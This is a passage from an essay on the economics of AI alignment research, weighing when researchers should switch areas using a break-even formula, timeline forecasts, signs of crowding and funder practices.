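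In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who were active at leading machine learning venues before 2012. That year a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on a standard image recognition test, and the field turned towards deep learning. Researchers who stuck closely to their old topics went on to publish more papers, but those papers had less impact. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly.

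The conferences had changed what they rewarded, so part of the penalty for staying may reflect fashion. But expertise in older methods, such as designing visual features by hand, did lose value. The pivot penalty depends on a researcher's existing knowledge remaining useful. When a method fails, as happened with many uses of sparse autoencoders, the researcher loses less by leaving it. Nanda and colleagues also found that interpretability skills transferred well to other safety work, which would reduce the penalty further.

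### What it takes to redirect a scientist

A funder that wants researchers to move into a neglected area has to persuade them that the move is worth the effort. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for calls for proposals on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much extra money scientists need before they will change direction.

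According to the abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), researchers need four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to change direction by one standard deviation. That implies a starting grant of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is not a big change. In an online appendix, Myers imagines a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a related animal disease, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

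*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that a funding call's similarity to researchers' past work affected applications much more than money did. The effect of being in the top percentile for similarity was roughly 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile. A larger budget therefore mostly attracts people who already work on similar topics. An alignment funder may do better by finding the neighbouring field with the right skills and describing the problem in terms its researchers recognise.

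Targeted funding can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Moving may also be cheaper in alignment than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Someone who studies public models can often change topics and keep using the same computer account. But scientists also stay because they like their subject and know the people in it.

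### A break-even rule

Suppose a researcher adds 1 unit of useful work a year in their current area. In a new area they would eventually add 1.5 units a year, but only 40% of that, or 0.6, in the first year. The 40% is an assumption, since Hill and colleagues measured the impact of papers, not how quickly a researcher recovers after switching areas.

| Time after the decision | Total if they stay | Total if they move |
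|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 1.8 years | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Moving pays after 1.8 years. More generally, if s is the yearly return from staying, n is the return in the new area once the researcher has caught up, f is the share of n they achieve while learning, and L is the length of the learning period in years, then

break-even time = L × n × (1 − f) ÷ (n − s)

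The formula applies when the new area is better in the long run but worse during the learning period (f × n is below s). If the researcher does at least as well in the new area from the start, the move causes no initial loss to recover.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the break-even time a lot. If the new area offers 1.2 a year instead of 1.5, the researcher needs 3.6 years to break even. If they catch up in six months instead of a year, they need only about 11 months. A researcher deciding whether to move should therefore spend some time finding out how fast they could learn the new work, not just debating which area is more important. A researcher who spends a month on a small project would lose at most a twelfth of a year's output and get a much better estimate.

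The figures must be marginal returns. Suppose the researcher produces one good result a year, but a colleague would have found half of them anyway. If the researcher leaves, the field loses only 0.5 results a year. The new area gives 0.6 even in the first year, so moving is better for the field from the start. Crowding therefore reduces the field's loss when a researcher leaves, though it doesn't reduce the loss to the researcher's own publication record.

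Short grants discourage moves that would produce more work over a longer period. If a funder reviews the researcher after one year, the move looks like a mistake, because the researcher has done 0.6 units of work instead of 1.0. After two years, the researcher is slightly ahead, with 2.1 units instead of 2.0. Mathematicians who changed subjects after the Soviet collapse often took years to publish their next paper, so even a two-year grant could end too soon for a move to a distant subject.

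### How many useful years are left?

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

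A researcher who moved in January 2027 under the original assumptions would break even in late October 2028, after all of those dates. If human research stopped being useful at the end of 2027, the researcher would have produced 0.6 units by moving and 1.0 by staying.

Others expect more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

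The most likely date is a poor guide on its own, because moving can gain more if there is a long time left than it loses if there is little. Suppose a researcher thinks one more useful year and five more useful years are equally likely. Moving loses 0.4 units in the first case and gains 1.6 in the second, for an average gain of 0.6. Staying would be the better choice only if they put the chance of having just one year above 80%.

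That calculation treats a unit of work as equally valuable in both cases. It may be worth more if AI progress is fast, because fewer people will have time to contribute before companies make important decisions. At even odds, the researcher should stay if work in the one-year case is worth more than four times as much as work in the other case. The decision depends on their guesses about how soon human research will stop mattering and how much more the work matters if that happens soon.

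People might still do useful work after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. They may need to check automated research, and someone who understands a neglected problem could direct agents towards it. AI tools could also shorten the learning period. The break-even date is therefore less discouraging than it looks, though nobody knows by how much.

People who are unsure about timelines can look for moves that produce something useful early. An interpretability researcher who starts building monitors for AI agents might achieve 80% of the new area's long-run return in the first year. If that return is the same 1.5 units, the first year yields 1.2, more than staying would give. A move into a mathematical theory that takes three years to learn might be better over a full career but worth nothing on a short timeline. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* suggests comparing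 safety projects partly by whether they remain useful under both short and long timelines, which its author thinks people seldom do.

### Signs that an area is crowded

To apply the rule, a researcher or funder has to estimate the marginal return in the current area. Several signs can help, but each can also appear in an area that still needs people.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
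|---|---|---|
| Several teams publish nearly the same result within weeks | Duplication | A new model or dataset can set everyone the same urgent question, and independent confirmation is useful |
| The last grants a funder approves are weaker than they used to be | A falling marginal return | The budget may have grown faster than the number of good applicants, or another funder may have taken the best ones |
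| Outsiders do the work without money from safety funders | Extra safety funding adds little | Outsiders may choose versions of the problem that are easy to publish and less relevant to serious risks |
| Progress slows on a fixed test | Depletion | Scores may be close to the maximum, or the test may no longer measure the problem |
| Newcomers need longer training | A growing burden of knowledge | A shortage of jobs can keep people in training after they are ready |

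As a research area grows, the number of duplicate pairs rises faster than the share of teams whose question is also taken by another team. Suppose 20 teams each pick one of 100 equally attractive questions at random. On average, about two pairs of teams will choose the same question. With 40 teams, there will be about eight such pairs, four times as many, but the share of teams with at least one rival will rise only from 17% to 32%. That share is a better measure of how much work is at risk of duplication, and even some of that work will be useful as a check.

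The most direct sign of marginal returns is the quality of the grants that only just won funding, because those are the projects a smaller budget would cut. Suppose a funder asks independent reviewers to score what each grant achieved after two years. Its 30 interpretability grants average 6 out of 10, but the five that only just won funding average 3. Its five multi-agent safety grants average 5, and the two that only just won funding average 4. Interpretability has the higher overall average, but the comparison of marginal grants suggests putting the next dollar into multi-agent safety. With so few grants, a one-point difference could easily be chance, so the funder would need several rounds of results before relying on it.

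Even a well-scored grant may have added little if the team would have done the work anyway. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among applications near the cut-off and then following both the winners and the losers. If most of the losers in an area find other money and finish the project, a grant there has a low marginal return however good the project is, whereas if most drop the idea, the work depends on the grant. The comparison would also show whether reviewers can tell borderline projects apart.

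It would also help to know how many people work on each kind of safety project, and for how much of their time. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* reports finding no such database and proposes building one. The database would have to include the company staff and academics whom existing headcounts miss.

### Newcomers can move for less

Someone entering alignment has to learn a new subject whichever area they pick, so they can compare areas without subtracting the output they would lose by leaving one. Suppose a newcomer would reach 40% of their eventual output in the first year in either area. They would add 0.4 units that year in the old area and 0.6 in the new one, so choosing the new one would put them ahead from the start. It might therefore make sense for a newcomer to choose the new area and for an experienced researcher to stay in the old one.

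A growing field can therefore correct much of its imbalance through its newcomers. In the earlier example of logarithmic returns, area A has 100 people and is ten times as important as area B, which has 5. The best division of these 105 people puts about 95 in A and 10 in B. If 20 more people arrive, the best division becomes about 114 and 11, so 14 newcomers should join A, 6 should join B, and nobody already in the field has to move. Most newcomers still go to A, even though the first one would do more good in B.

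Newcomers face other obstacles. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that the average change of field between applicants' earlier work and their chosen PhD programme was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. A recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of this penalty, but on the study's main measure that result could be due to chance. It is still sensible for a newcomer to find someone in the area who can vouch for them, since that person can also tell them which questions others are already working on.

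The availability of mentors may limit a newcomer's choice of area more than the newcomer's own preferences do. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects that four alignment training programmes offered and sorted them by theme, treating each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. A newcomer who enters an area without mentors may take far longer to become useful, which lengthens the break-even time. A neglected area with two or three good supervisors is a much better choice than one with none.

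Established researchers have more to lose by moving, but also more ways to limit the loss. They can change only their problem or only their method, so that part of their experience remains useful. They can also join people who know the new area, or spend a fifth of their time there before committing. In the Bao study, people who had been more successful under an old approach tended to adapt more slowly to the new one, which suggests that the most successful researchers should be wary of their own reluctance to move.

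Losing funding can force a move that the researcher would not otherwise choose. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) looked at American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and then had trouble getting grants. Those who changed topics lost less funding, but changing topics was also associated with lower citation impact. The switch may have helped their careers without improving the science. An alignment researcher whose funder abandons an area faces a similar choice, and if many people leave afterwards, their departure is weak evidence about whether good questions remain.

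### How alignment funders choose

The NIH uses targeted calls partly to fill what its staff call "portfolio gaps", areas where it has no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, said the calls could "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Staff told Myers that requests from Congress also influence the topics. Looking for gaps is still a simple method that an alignment funder could copy, provided someone also asks why each gap exists.

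In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took a broader approach. Through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it offered about $40 million over five months for research areas that it and its technical advisers thought would have high leverage. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good proposals. When a budget can grow, funding a strong proposal in a popular area doesn't have to displace one in a neglected area.

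A funder that supports several areas does not need a separate limit for each one if it holds all proposals to the same standard. It stops funding an area when the next proposal there falls below that standard, so the last grants in different areas should be about equally good. This works only if reviewers judge what a grant would add, not just how good the proposal is.

Coefficient Giving considers neglectedness when it judges projects. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, interview outside experts, and try to interest potential grantees in important neglected work. In 2026 the funder also began asking people to start new organisations, and its *Project Tailwind* tells potential founders, "There are critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." A new organisation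 can bring several people into an empty area at once, which helps if the area needs a critical mass. These descriptions show that Coefficient Giving pays attention to neglected work, but they don't show how much weight it gives neglectedness against quality, or how marginal grants in different areas compare.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million, tries to draw in researchers from other disciplines. Its research agenda includes questions for people in complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Scientists' choice of problems depends strongly on similarity to their past work, so this agenda may attract people whom a general call for alignment research would miss.

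Other funders have their own priorities. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, which lists a call by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, describes awards of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The researcher in the example would have time to break even with a three-year award but not with a one-year award. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests some directions but deliberately leaves the list open, so the credits could pay for a cheap trial of a new topic. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects that rely heavily on AI and whose members will work in person at one of its hubs, but a project in an already crowded area can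 meet both conditions.

The total amount of funding may soon change more than its distribution. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public. If 1% of that reached alignment research, it would be $400 million a year, ten times what the 2025 call expected to spend. Good researchers and mentors would then be much scarcer than grants, and a funder might have to accept weaker projects in every area or pay more people to retrain.

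Funding could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Several large safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could force them all to cut back at once. It might also slow AI progress, which would give researchers more years to benefit from a move just when funders could no longer pay for it. Anyone planning a long move could ask for the money in advance, or keep some work going that another funder would support.

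### Why some people should stay

If everyone responds to the same evidence of crowding, too many people may leave. In the example of areas A and B, the combined value of the two areas is highest if five people move from A to B. If 11 move, the gain disappears. If 30 move, the combined value falls by about nine times as much as moving five would have raised it. These figures don't account for retraining. A funder that believes an area is neglected could announce a fixed number of places, fill them, and check the results before offering more.

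A crowded area also needs people who know it well enough to judge new work. When most of its papers come from outside the safety community, a funder that withdraws completely may lose the people who could tell it which of those papers matter. Paying two or three experienced researchers to replicate important results and build shared tests may add more than it did when the area was small, because their work now helps more people avoid mistakes.

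Other researchers may have good reason to stay because they disagree with the majority. In interpretability, funding a few people to test the early assumption about neurons might have saved years of work. Those people would have needed to know the area well, but a funder looking only at the number of people in interpretability would have seen them as the first to move elsewhere.
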